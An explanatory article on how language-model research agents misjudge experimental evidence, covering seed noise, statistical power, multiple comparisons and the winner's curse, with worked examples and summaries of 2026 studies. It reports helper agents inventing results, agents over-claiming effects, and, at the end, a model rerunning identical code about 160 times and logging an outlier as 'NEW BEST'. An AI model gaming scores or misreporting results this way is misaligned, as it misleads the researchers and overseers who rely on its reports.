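# Statistical errors by language models working as machine learning research assistants

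## What a research assistant model does and what a sound comparison requires

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now run machine learning experiments with little human help. A model doing this work is called a *research agent*. It plans experiments, runs code, reads the output and reports conclusions over many steps. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, supplies its tools, memory, instructions and budgets. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of the research, which excludes a chat in which a person directs every step.

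An agent can write working code, train forty models overnight and still conclude that a method helps when its own logged results don't support that. Ding and colleagues point out that a finished manuscript can be wrong because, for example, its claim rests on a weak baseline, a run nobody can reproduce, or one result picked afterwards from many attempts. Human researchers make the same mistakes, and statisticians named most of them decades ago, but agents make more of the decisions without a person involved.

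### The work loop

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, present the research loop as an algorithm. They gave one general-purpose model a question about the design of image-recognition networks, a computing budget and a cluster to run jobs on. On each pass, the agent reads its research log and may search the literature. It proposes a change to a single variable, edits the code, and writes down its motivation before anything runs. Then it submits one experiment and ends its turn. When the job finishes, the agent extracts the score from the training output and records the score, the difference from the current best version, and a short interpretation. If the score beats the current best, the changed version becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, the agent reverts the change.

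Other systems differ in the details. *autoresearch*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is summarised in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026). It has an agent work unattended through the night, modifying training code, running experiments of fixed length, keeping or discarding each change and recording the outcome. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents works from one shared record of requests, saved models, measurements and notes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents propose ideas, analyse data and train models in whatever order they choose, and post findings to a common forum.

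All of this depends on the *experiment log*, which in a well-kept project records every run with its settings, scores and errors. The log in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also includes hypotheses, code changes and crash summaries, and the agents read it before each new proposal.

Every step requires statistical judgement, though it often doesn't look like statistics. When the agent reads the log, it has to decide which earlier results to believe. If a lucky score is logged as a finding, it becomes a premise for everything that follows. When the agent proposes a change, it has to choose what to compare the change with and what would count as failure. The scaffold in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) forces that choice by requiring the agent to submit a hypothesis, an expected mechanism, an explicit comparison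 with the prior best and a numerical criterion for abandoning the idea before any run.

An agent launching runs has to decide how to allocate its computing time. Ten hours can cover ten variants run once or two variants run five times, and those plans answer different questions. The agent also needs a rule for reruns, because repeating only the disappointing runs and keeping the better score will push its average up. In Safdar and Saadeldin's algorithm, the keep-or-revert step compares one score with another without allowing for how much either would have changed on a rerun. When the agent writes up the results, it can easily report a score of 63 against 61 as "improves honesty".

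### An example: ten runs and a new loss term

Suppose an agent is testing whether adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, makes a small language model more honest. The extra term penalizes the model whenever its answer under pressure from a user contradicts its answer without pressure. A benchmark of test questions then gives the model an honesty score from 0 to 100.

The setting is realistic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have agents do similar work on models of two to seven billion parameters, with about half an hour of training on one graphics processor per method. The researchers measure deception with MASK, a public benchmark for detecting statements that contradict the model's own stated beliefs. The scores below are invented.

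A *run* is one execution of a training or evaluation job with fixed settings. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the model sees its examples, and a *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices. Repeating a run with the same seed should, hardware quirks aside, give the same score. Changing only the seed moves it. The agent's log holds ten runs:

| Setting | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
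|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the term (weight 0) | 61 | 58 | 64 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| With the term (weight 0.1) | 63 | 66 | 59 | 64 | 63 | 63 |

An agent that ran only seed 2 would have found an eight-point gain, while one that ran only seed 3 would have found a five-point loss.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely the runs scatter. For the runs without the term, the distances from the mean of 61 are 0, −3, +3, −1 and +1. Their squares add up to 20. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 5, and the square root of 5 is 2.2 points. The runs with the term have a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

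The *standard error* measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). Here it is 1.0 point without the term and 1.1 with it. Adding seeds shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, so a chart marked "± 1.0" can make noisy training look steady if readers can't tell which of the two is shown. A few runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With three runs, according to *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the calculated value.

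The effect of interest is the two-point difference between the means. Combining the two standard errors above gives this difference a standard error of √(1.0² + 1.1²), or about 1.5 points. Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, gives a 95% *confidence interval*, a range from about −1.5 to +5.5 points, so the data are compatible with the term doing slight harm or helping a good deal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true effect over many valid uses, and is not a property of any single interval.

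The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one, if the hypothesis under test and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Here the hypothesis is that the term has no effect (the *null hypothesis*), and the p-value is about 0.22. If the term did nothing, roughly 22 of every 100 repetitions of the whole experiment would produce a gap at least this large relative to the scatter, in either direction. The p-value is not the probability that the term is useless. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and 0.22 is well above that. Greenland and colleagues include among the other assumptions that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present, which matters a great deal for an agent in a loop.

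The choice of test questions also adds random error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, treats each evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to quantify that noise. If the honesty benchmark has 200 questions and marks each answer as honest or not, a score of 61 has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / 200), or about 3.4 points, from the choice of questions alone. Running more seeds does not reduce this error. Two settings tested on the same questions share much of it, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects either score.

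A score describes one trained model, but the agent wants to report something about the loss term. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish the *model*, a particular set of trained weights, from the *learning approach*, the procedure that produced it. They argue that when training depends on chance, a better model does not establish a better approach. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, make the same distinction between "systems" and "methods", and note that each needs its own way of computing confidence intervals. A company that wants to release the seed-2 model as it is needs to measure that model's performance on questions that were not used to choose it. The claim that the loss term raises honesty is about models nobody has trained yet,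 so testing it requires repeated training runs.

### Four questions for any conclusion

A conclusion from such a log has to survive four questions:

1. Is the difference larger than the noise?
2. How many things did the agent try?
3. Did anything else differ between the groups?
4. Does the evidence support the stated cause?

The two-point gain across the ten runs has a standard error of 1.5, so it is too small to distinguish from chance. But the runs don't show that the term has no effect, because the confidence interval includes a gain of five points.

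The table doesn't show how many settings or metrics the agent tried. The agent may have tested a dozen weights for the loss term and reported the best one, 0.1, or computed six metrics and found that only honesty rose. In either case, the agent picked this comparison because it looked good, and a p-value calculated as if it were the only comparison loses its meaning.

A sound comparison also keeps the other settings the same. Suppose the agent raised the step limit while editing the code, so the runs with the new term trained for 1,200 steps instead of 1,000. The longer training could raise the score by itself. Training length would then be a *confounder*, a factor that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. With a thousand seeds, the agent would measure the combined effect of both changes very precisely but still could not separate them.

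Even a clean, repeatable gain doesn't show why the score rose. The agent might write that the term teaches the model to hold on to its beliefs under pressure, but the model may simply have learned to hedge, and hedged answers rarely contradict anything. One of the proposals for reducing deception that Chen and colleagues reprint requires that hedging not increase, because a model that stops expressing beliefs would look safer while being less honest. The runs could show that the score rises when the term is added, but the claim about beliefs would need a separate experiment.

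### Errors of inference, bugs and deception

An agent can reach a wrong conclusion because of a bug as well as because of bad statistics. If it mistyped the formula so that the new term always equals zero, all ten runs trained in the same way and the experiment recorded in the log never took place. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) classes such a bug as an implementation error, meaning that a sound idea was executed incorrectly, and distinguishes it from failing to revise a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, instead sort failures by stage into planning, implementation, execution and forming a conclusion. Statistical errors are errors of inference, which arise mostly in planning and in the conclusion. In these cases the code did what the agent thought it did, but the agent designed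 a comparison that could not answer the question or drew a conclusion that the scores did not support.

Deception requires an aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, which excludes plain mistakes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a test of intent from earlier work by Ward and others. Under this test, an agent caused an outcome on purpose if another action would have suited it just as well had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

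A report might state that "the loss term raised honesty from 58 to 66" without mentioning the other eight runs. The agent may have mistaken seed 2 for a typical case, a faulty script may have loaded only that seed's results, or the agent may have wanted its reader to believe in a large gain. The sentence would read the same in all three cases. Rerunning the script will expose the bug, but telling a mistake from deceit is harder because, as Smith and colleagues argue, the distinction rests on claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They suggest placing the model in closely related situations and watching what changes. For example, one could tell the agent that a null result is just as welcome and see whether it then reports the missing runs. Even if it did, the agent might only have been following cues about what the reader wanted, with no plan to mislead anyone. *Steering Automated Scientific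 Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* groups misread and fabricated results together as claims unsupported by the agent's own data, and an outside observer often cannot determine more than that a claim is unsupported.

Honest mistakes by research agents may be dangerous in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Laboratories want agents for this work because, as Wen and colleagues explain, there are far too few people to pursue all the promising directions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that using agents this way could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is *scheming*, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Part of their reason is how the field gets its feedback. A team trying to make a model better at programming can measure something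 close to what it cares about, and later work tends to expose a false finding. An alignment team cannot release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so it relies on stand-ins such as an honesty score. If a laboratory wrongly concludes from ten noisy runs that a loss term works, the first clear sign of the error could come after the model is in use.

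## Noise between runs and experiments too small to settle a question

To judge whether a gain is larger than the noise, an agent needs to know the *seed variance*, which is how much the score varies between runs that differ only in seed. Researchers usually report it as a standard deviation.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes for a language model, initially ranked recipes on one run each, which assumes that a second run would return the same score. To learn how precise the scores were, the researchers repeated training with only the seed changed. The spread in scores was about twice the error bar that people usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions.

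Noise varies so much between settings that no single number of seeds suits every experiment. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), which trains language models from scratch, the baseline's average benchmark score had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across three seeds. Three seeds each were enough to distinguish the QK-Norm modification from the baseline (p = 0.015). Agent evaluations are much noisier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 task attempts by six agent systems, and the success rate from a single run varied over a range 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points wide, depending on the system. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word.

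A single run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, accepts one seed for a claim about training speed if the measurement covers repeated batches, because the variation within the run bounds the error. It does not accept one seed for a claim of a two-point gain in accuracy.

Agents can also mistake noise for a bug. Fulcrum, which is building a benchmark for AI research agents, gave several models a program that trains an image classifier to 94% accuracy and asked them to make it faster. In early trials, the starting program reached almost exactly 94%, so ordinary variation between runs put some first submissions just below the target. The agents then kept trying to fix a program that had nothing wrong with it (Fulcrum, 2026, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*). If they had run the unchanged program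 ten times, they would have seen scores on both sides of 94%. Fulcrum solved the problem by lengthening the training schedule to leave a margin above the target.

Some scaffolds now measure the noise between runs. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* measures seed noise before it credits any improvement. *AutoScientists* (2026) estimates the noise from repeated runs of the same code, accepts a gain outright only if it exceeds two standard deviations, and sends smaller gains to a rerun. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because the new score and the old one are both noisy and their difference has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of either. If the old score was a typical one, a change with no effect would pass about 8% of the time.

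### Statistical power

Suppose an agent compares a new training method with a baseline, using three seeds for each. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the new method's average is 1.0 point higher. The standard error of that gain is 0.8 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.65 points. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval for the gain is about −0.8 to 2.8 points. The p-value is about 0.20.

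*Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the method adds 1.0 point, this experiment has a power of about 0.22. With scatter of 0.8, the observed gain has to reach about 1.8 points before the p-value falls to 0.05. A method with a true gain of 1.0 reaches that only by luck, so the gains that pass will mostly be exaggerated.

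The number of seeds needed per arm is roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ true gain)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. Here the formula gives 10, and a correction for small samples raises that to about 11.

| Seeds per arm | Standard error of the gain | Power to detect a true gain of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
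| 5 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many seeds, or roughly 40 per arm in this case. The honesty experiment in the previous section, which had a two-point gain and scatter of about 2.4, would have needed about 24 runs per setting instead of five.

A *false positive* is a reported effect where none exists. When a method does nothing, a valid test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time, however many seeds the agent uses. An *underpowered null* is a failure to detect an effect in an experiment that had little chance of detecting it. If the true gain is 1.0, an agent with three seeds per arm will get a null result 78% of the time. The agent can correctly report that it did not detect a gain, but it would be wrong to conclude that the method does not work.

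An agent that drops an idea after a null result with three seeds per arm does so on almost no evidence. Suppose half of the agent's ideas add one point and the other half do nothing, so any one idea has a 50% chance of working before the experiment. After a null result with three seeds per arm, the chance is still 45%. After a null result with eleven, it falls to 17%.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports a comparison of its method with four baselines in a noisy test environment. The researchers could not show a difference with five seeds, but with fifteen they found one against every baseline, each with a p-value below 0.002. They then simulated the original test by resampling the observed scores, assuming that the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times those of their own method. The simulated test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and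 84% with fifteen.

Showing that two methods perform equally well requires a different test. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) start with a margin, chosen in advance, below which a difference would not matter in practice. The researcher may claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin. Knopov had earlier compared two training methods with two runs each and found them within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Although that difference was smaller than the margin of 0.01, the test did not establish equivalence. Knopov and Shvai calculate that it had about a 3% chance of doing so with two runs per method, and that reaching 80% takes about twelve runs per method even if the two are exactly equal. In the three-seed example above, the 90% interval extends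 1.4 points either side of the observed gain, so the agent could not have shown equivalence to within one point even if the two averages had been identical.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the noise, then choosing the smallest improvement worth caring about, then doing the power calculation. The pilot is the weak point, because underestimating the noise by chance leads to an experiment that is too small. Knopov and Shvai found in simulations that planning with a cautious upper estimate of the noise substantially reduces this problem. The expense is in the runs, since an agent can do the arithmetic in seconds.

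### Zero out of fourteen

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, withdrew one of their claims because of this kind of noise. They were correcting a computer-use agent, a model that reads screenshots and then clicks and types. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. Four attempts to train the model to click it gave 0 successes out of 14, and an earlier draft of the paper concluded that training could not fix this error.

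They then repeated one of the training methods with five seeds. On screens from fresh attempts at the task, the five trained models made the correct click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, compared with 0.05 for the untrained model. Results varied very widely between seeds, and the earlier result had come from the low end of that range.

Even if the 14 failures had been independent, they would not have shown that success was impossible. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calculates that with no successes in eight runs, the upper end of a 95% interval for the true success rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/8), or about 0.37. The same formula gives 0.23 for 14 runs. But 14 outcomes from four training attempts provide less information than 14 separate trainings, because outcomes from the same trained model tend to be correlated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* likewise notes that the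 200 questions in its test set are not equivalent to 200 training seeds.

Sahu and Pandey's new average click rate is also far less certain than the published interval suggests. They report a rate of 0.53 with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.63, which they computed by pooling 105 outcomes, 21 screens for each of five trained models. Treating the five models as the units instead gives a rough interval from 0.05 to beyond 1. In a later set of trainings on fresh data, the average was 0.29. One model's click rate of 0.86 is still enough to refute the old claim of "cannot".

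In that later experiment, Sahu and Pandey also measured the sources of the noise. They drew three batches of training data, trained models with eight seeds on each batch, and tested every model. On the Indeed task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance. The training seed accounted for at most 10%, retesting a fixed model added essentially nothing, and most of the rest was variation between runs that the seed did not control. In one case, they retrained an identical configuration and the click rate went from 0.05 to 0.86. An agent that varies only the seed, on one batch of data, can therefore badly underestimate how much its result would change if somebody repeated the work.

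The results also seemed to fall into two clusters, one near 0.09 and the other near 0.80. If so, "0.53 plus or minus 0.35" describes a typical run poorly. The evidence for two clusters is only suggestive, because the test on ten runs gave a p-value of 0.07. That misses the usual 0.05 threshold, although the paper describes it as a rejection of the null hypothesis.

Sahu and Pandey calculate that five runs are enough to show that a repair beats the untrained model, but that about 46 runs of each are needed to distinguish two noisy repairs whose success rates differ by 0.18. They had to withdraw a second claim, which relied on a single-seed curve where performance rose from 0.47 to 0.82 as they added training examples. On replication, the averages were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40.

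### One idea, many programs

An agent that writes its own code adds another source of noise. It will usually write two different programs if asked twice to implement the same idea, and the programs may score differently. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by having agents independently implement the same written description of each idea many times and comparing the scores. The study covers 3,048 requests, each for one program, across 31 tabular classification tasks. The ideas were modest changes to a standard classifier, such as stopping training early or filtering out some input features.

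The largest part of the study used 18 of the tasks. For each idea, agents wrote five programs as evidence for choosing between ideas, then twelve new ones to measure how good the idea really was. Agents in the Bounded condition were limited to four model calls, while those in the Agentic condition worked in a longer session in which they could read and edit files.

Among programs that an AI judge accepted as faithful to the description, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points in the Bounded condition and 1.0 in the Agentic one. Yet across the whole study, between 69% and 83% of programs in each group scored exactly the same with all three seeds. An agent that reran its one program with new seeds would often have seen no noise and might have concluded that it had measured the idea precisely.

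Programs that won on the development data beat fresh implementations of the same idea by an average of 0.38 points in the Bounded condition (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 in the Agentic one (0.05 to 1.12), so part of each idea's apparent advantage came from its particular implementation. These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The median gap across tasks was only about 0.03 points or less, and among programs that the judge accepted as faithful, removing a single task cut the Agentic gap from 0.33 to 0.01.

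The study's main tests compared rules for combining scores, such as averaging five programs instead of trusting one, to see whether they led to better choices between ideas. None of the four tests found a significant difference, with p-values of at least 0.56 after adjustment for multiple tests. The results do not rule out an effect, since the Bounded interval for one program against the average of five ran from a loss of 0.42 points to a benefit of 0.34. On seven of the 18 tasks, every rule chose equally well, so those tasks could not show a difference between the rules.

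Ning and colleagues also worked out that, for a fixed budget and at the costs they recorded, writing more programs and running each with one seed gave the most precise estimate of an idea's quality. That advice suits small classifiers that train in seconds and whose scores barely change with the seed. It may not carry over to neural networks, where running an extra seed can take hours and scores vary a lot between seeds.

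### How much evidence agents ask for

Research agents often skip these precautions. Ding and colleagues say that agent-produced studies commonly present a single seed as representative and make comparisons without estimating variance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recounts four attempts at autonomous research. The agents ran one idea with a single seed and showed little awareness of statistical validity despite clear instructions.

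*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured the standard of evidence that agents apply when nobody sets one. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight candidate predictors, and had to say whether its own model would beat a forecast based on the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, nothing predicted the returns. GPT-6.1 Sol claimed that its model would win in 16% of these, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34%, the open model Qwen3-32B in 35%, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional regression test, corrected for checking several predictors, gave a false positive in 8%.

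When Liu planted a weak predictor that explained 1% of the variance in returns, Opus 5.5 reported success in 74% of the datasets, compared with 56% for the conventional test. Much of this gap arose because the agent accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the conventional test until it gave as many false positives as each agent, none of the three commercial models clearly beat it, and Qwen3-32B did much worse.

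Liu then added a sentence to the instructions telling the commercial agents to report success only if they could reject "no predictability" at the 5% level, allowing for everything they had tried. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but detection of the real predictor also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus 5.5, from 71% to 15% for Terra and from 59% to 6% for Sol. A conventional test strict enough to give only 1% false positives would still have found the predictor about 25% of the time, so Sol and Terra missed it more often than necessary. With a fixed dataset, reducing false positives means missing some real effects, but an agent that can launch more training runs can reduce both errors.

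### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents abandoning ideas after small tests. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent cannot look up the answer because the papers are unpublished, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

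The first question, Personas, was whether one can separate a language model's habitual styles of behaviour into traits and control them by changing its weights. The second, TabPFN, was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because new data differ from the examples it was given. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw and had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 in model credits and a separate GPU budget. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper scored 1 (strong reject).

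Both graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then rejected those hypotheses using small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They had started with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection moved them towards something weaker. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within fourteen hours. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five because a quick test of the first candidate looked promising. It never properly examined the others. It later dropped its planned headline claim, that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours, after an early null result. It then scaled up the negative finding across several larger models, spending far more computing time on it than it had on the original claim.

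Money doesn't explain the small tests. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, and none worked. Its paper's main finding was that no such signal could beat methods that ignore the model's internals. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". More data on each signal would have solved only part of the problem, because even precise null results on six signals are weak evidence about a seventh. The agent's own AI reviewer had raised almost the same objection. Across about fifteen rounds of such reviews, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and they did not run a stronger test of the original idea.

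The experimental setup may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to say that they had found nothing worth publishing. But *Agon* (2026), which describes a different research system, also reports that models give up on an idea after one negative experiment, even though a bug in the code is often the more likely explanation.

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had saved, and found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Seven of the twelve collaborators surveyed before the runs had expected selective reporting. The agents tended to start with marketable claims and withdraw them when tests failed to support them. For example, the Personas agent ran a comparison with a rival method on an equal training budget, and the result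 overturned its own headline claim. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught the problem before the final draft.

The TabPFN agent also caught a statistical error in its own work without a person prompting it. When a replication on a second model briefly seemed to reverse its negative finding, the agent spot-checked the statistics and found the mistake. But that result contradicted the agent's draft, and a single case can't show whether the agent would have checked a result that agreed with the draft as carefully.

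Two questions and five runs are a small sample. Two of the runs were pilots without extended reasoning that were not sent to the outside graders, and one was a later check with another model. By the formula from the "0/14" case, two rejections out of two are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 84%. The detailed logs are stronger evidence than the count, but they need interpretation, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A reader of the essay objected that the evaluation tests the scaffold as much as the model. The scaffold, OpenClaw, did have a bug that forced 14 session resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas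 run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time.

To check whether the scaffold caused these problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also failed to run experiments with adequate statistical power. It had the opposite budget problem: it spent its $3,000 in just over two days while cycling through hypotheses, and began scaling up a candidate only after it had spent most of the money. It did register its hypotheses in advance, find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, and report a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. Kirgis and colleagues also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to study the pilot runs and improve the scaffold, but it made broad changes based on a single example.

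## Choosing the best result from many runs

More seeds make a single comparison more reliable, but an agent that tries dozens of variants and reports the best one also has the problem of *multiple comparisons*. Testing many variants, metrics or subsets raises the chance that one looks good by luck, so the agent is more likely to report a false improvement. Even when the best variant is a real improvement, its score usually overstates how large the improvement is.

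### How luck produces a winner

Suppose an agent tests k variants that have no effect, and counts a variant as a success if its improvement passes a significance threshold a. Each variant has a probability 1 − a of correctly failing the test. If the tests are independent, all k variants fail with probability (1 − a)^k, so the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − a)^k. With 20 variants and a 5% threshold, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. At the same threshold, an agent that keeps testing useless variants until one passes will need 20 attempts on average.

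The tests are often not independent. If the agent compares all 20 variants with the same baseline runs, an unlucky baseline makes every variant look better. If the baseline has as many runs as each variant, the chance of at least one false success drops to about 34%. But the false successes then tend to occur together, and an agent could easily misread them as confirming each other.

Luck also inflates the best score when nobody runs a significance test. Suppose the agent runs each of the 20 useless variants once, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 1.5 points better than average even though all the variants are equally good.

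| Useless variants tried | Chance of at least one false success at 5% | Average lead of the best single run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.0 |

Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the case where some variants really are better than others. In a simplified form, the share of the winner's lead that is real is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the variants' true quality and e is the standard deviation of the noise. If s is 0.4 and e is 0.8, the best of 20 will lead the average variant by about 1.7 points, of which about 0.3 are real and the rest are luck. The real share shrinks as research progresses, because the remaining ideas tend to differ less. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research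 Agents* (2026) notes that near a strong baseline, differences between candidates are often within the noise of the evaluation.

### Testing the winner again

An agent can legitimately try many variants and keep the best, but it is a mistake to report the score that decided the choice. The agent should choose the winner on one set of data, usually called the validation set, and then measure it on data that played no part in the choice. This second score has no upward bias, however many variants the agent tried. In the example above, the winner of the 20 useless variants would lead by 1.5 points in the search but, on average, by nothing in the retest.

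The retest has to resample the same source of randomness that the agent selected over. If the agent kept the best of 20 models trained with different seeds, testing that model on new questions gives it a fair score, but a claim about the training method needs new seeds. The scaffold in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* therefore reruns the agent's top few configurations on new seeds and reports the average of those runs instead of the best original score. It also rejects any configuration the agent has already tried, so the agent can't rerun identical code until it gets a high score by chance.

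A held-out set stays untouched only if the agent can't reach it. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the test data are not in the agent's container, and only the human operator runs the final evaluation, after the search is over. In Chen and colleagues' work on alignment failures, agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure on three to five benchmarks whose scores they could see. The researchers then compared the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Because they used this comparison to choose among methods, they treated the hidden benchmark as a validation set and used a separate behavioural audit, which played no part in selection, as the final test.

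### Correcting for the number of tests

When there are no fresh data, the agent can require stronger evidence from each test. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 variants, each one needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower, instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%, even when the tests are correlated.

The stricter threshold lowers statistical power. In the earlier example of a method that adds one point with scatter of 0.8, eleven seeds per arm gave 80% power. At the stricter threshold, power falls to about a third, and getting back to 80% takes about 22 seeds per arm.

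A less strict approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of announced successes that are false, instead of the chance of even one false success. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i / k. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and all the others are above 0.05. The first three limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so the procedure accepts all three results, while Bonferroni accepts only one. An agent choosing ideas for a larger experiment can tolerate a few false leads and might prefer this procedure, but Bonferroni is safer for a single headline claim.

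Both methods require k, which is hard to count when an agent runs the search. The log may record 20 runs but omit the metrics the agent looked at and ignored, or the half-finished runs it stopped. The agent also chooses each experiment after seeing the last result, so different noise would have led it to different experiments. Choosing among several defensible analyses adds comparisons that aren't recorded as runs.

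Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, get around this by counting everything the agent could have done. After each submission, their agent receives one bit of feedback, which indicates whether the new model beat the best so far. If the training data and random choices are fixed, the sequence of bits determines every model the agent will submit. With 50 submissions, about 14 million sequences could lead to a seventh improvement.

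Correcting for 14 million tests is practical because the margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. The margin is √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n), where N is the number of possible sequences, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 5,000 examples and a total error chance of 5% split among seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. On a benchmark with 200 questions, the seventh model's margin is more than 23 points, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes.

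On all eight datasets that Bertran and colleagues tried, agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat agents that saw the full scores.

### 160 experiments after the work was done

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an agent that knowingly sought a lucky score. A user had asked the model to make a program run faster. After finishing the optimization, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind", in which it reran identical code. It wrote in its notes that the stable median time was about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", although this was an outlier of only about two standard deviations.

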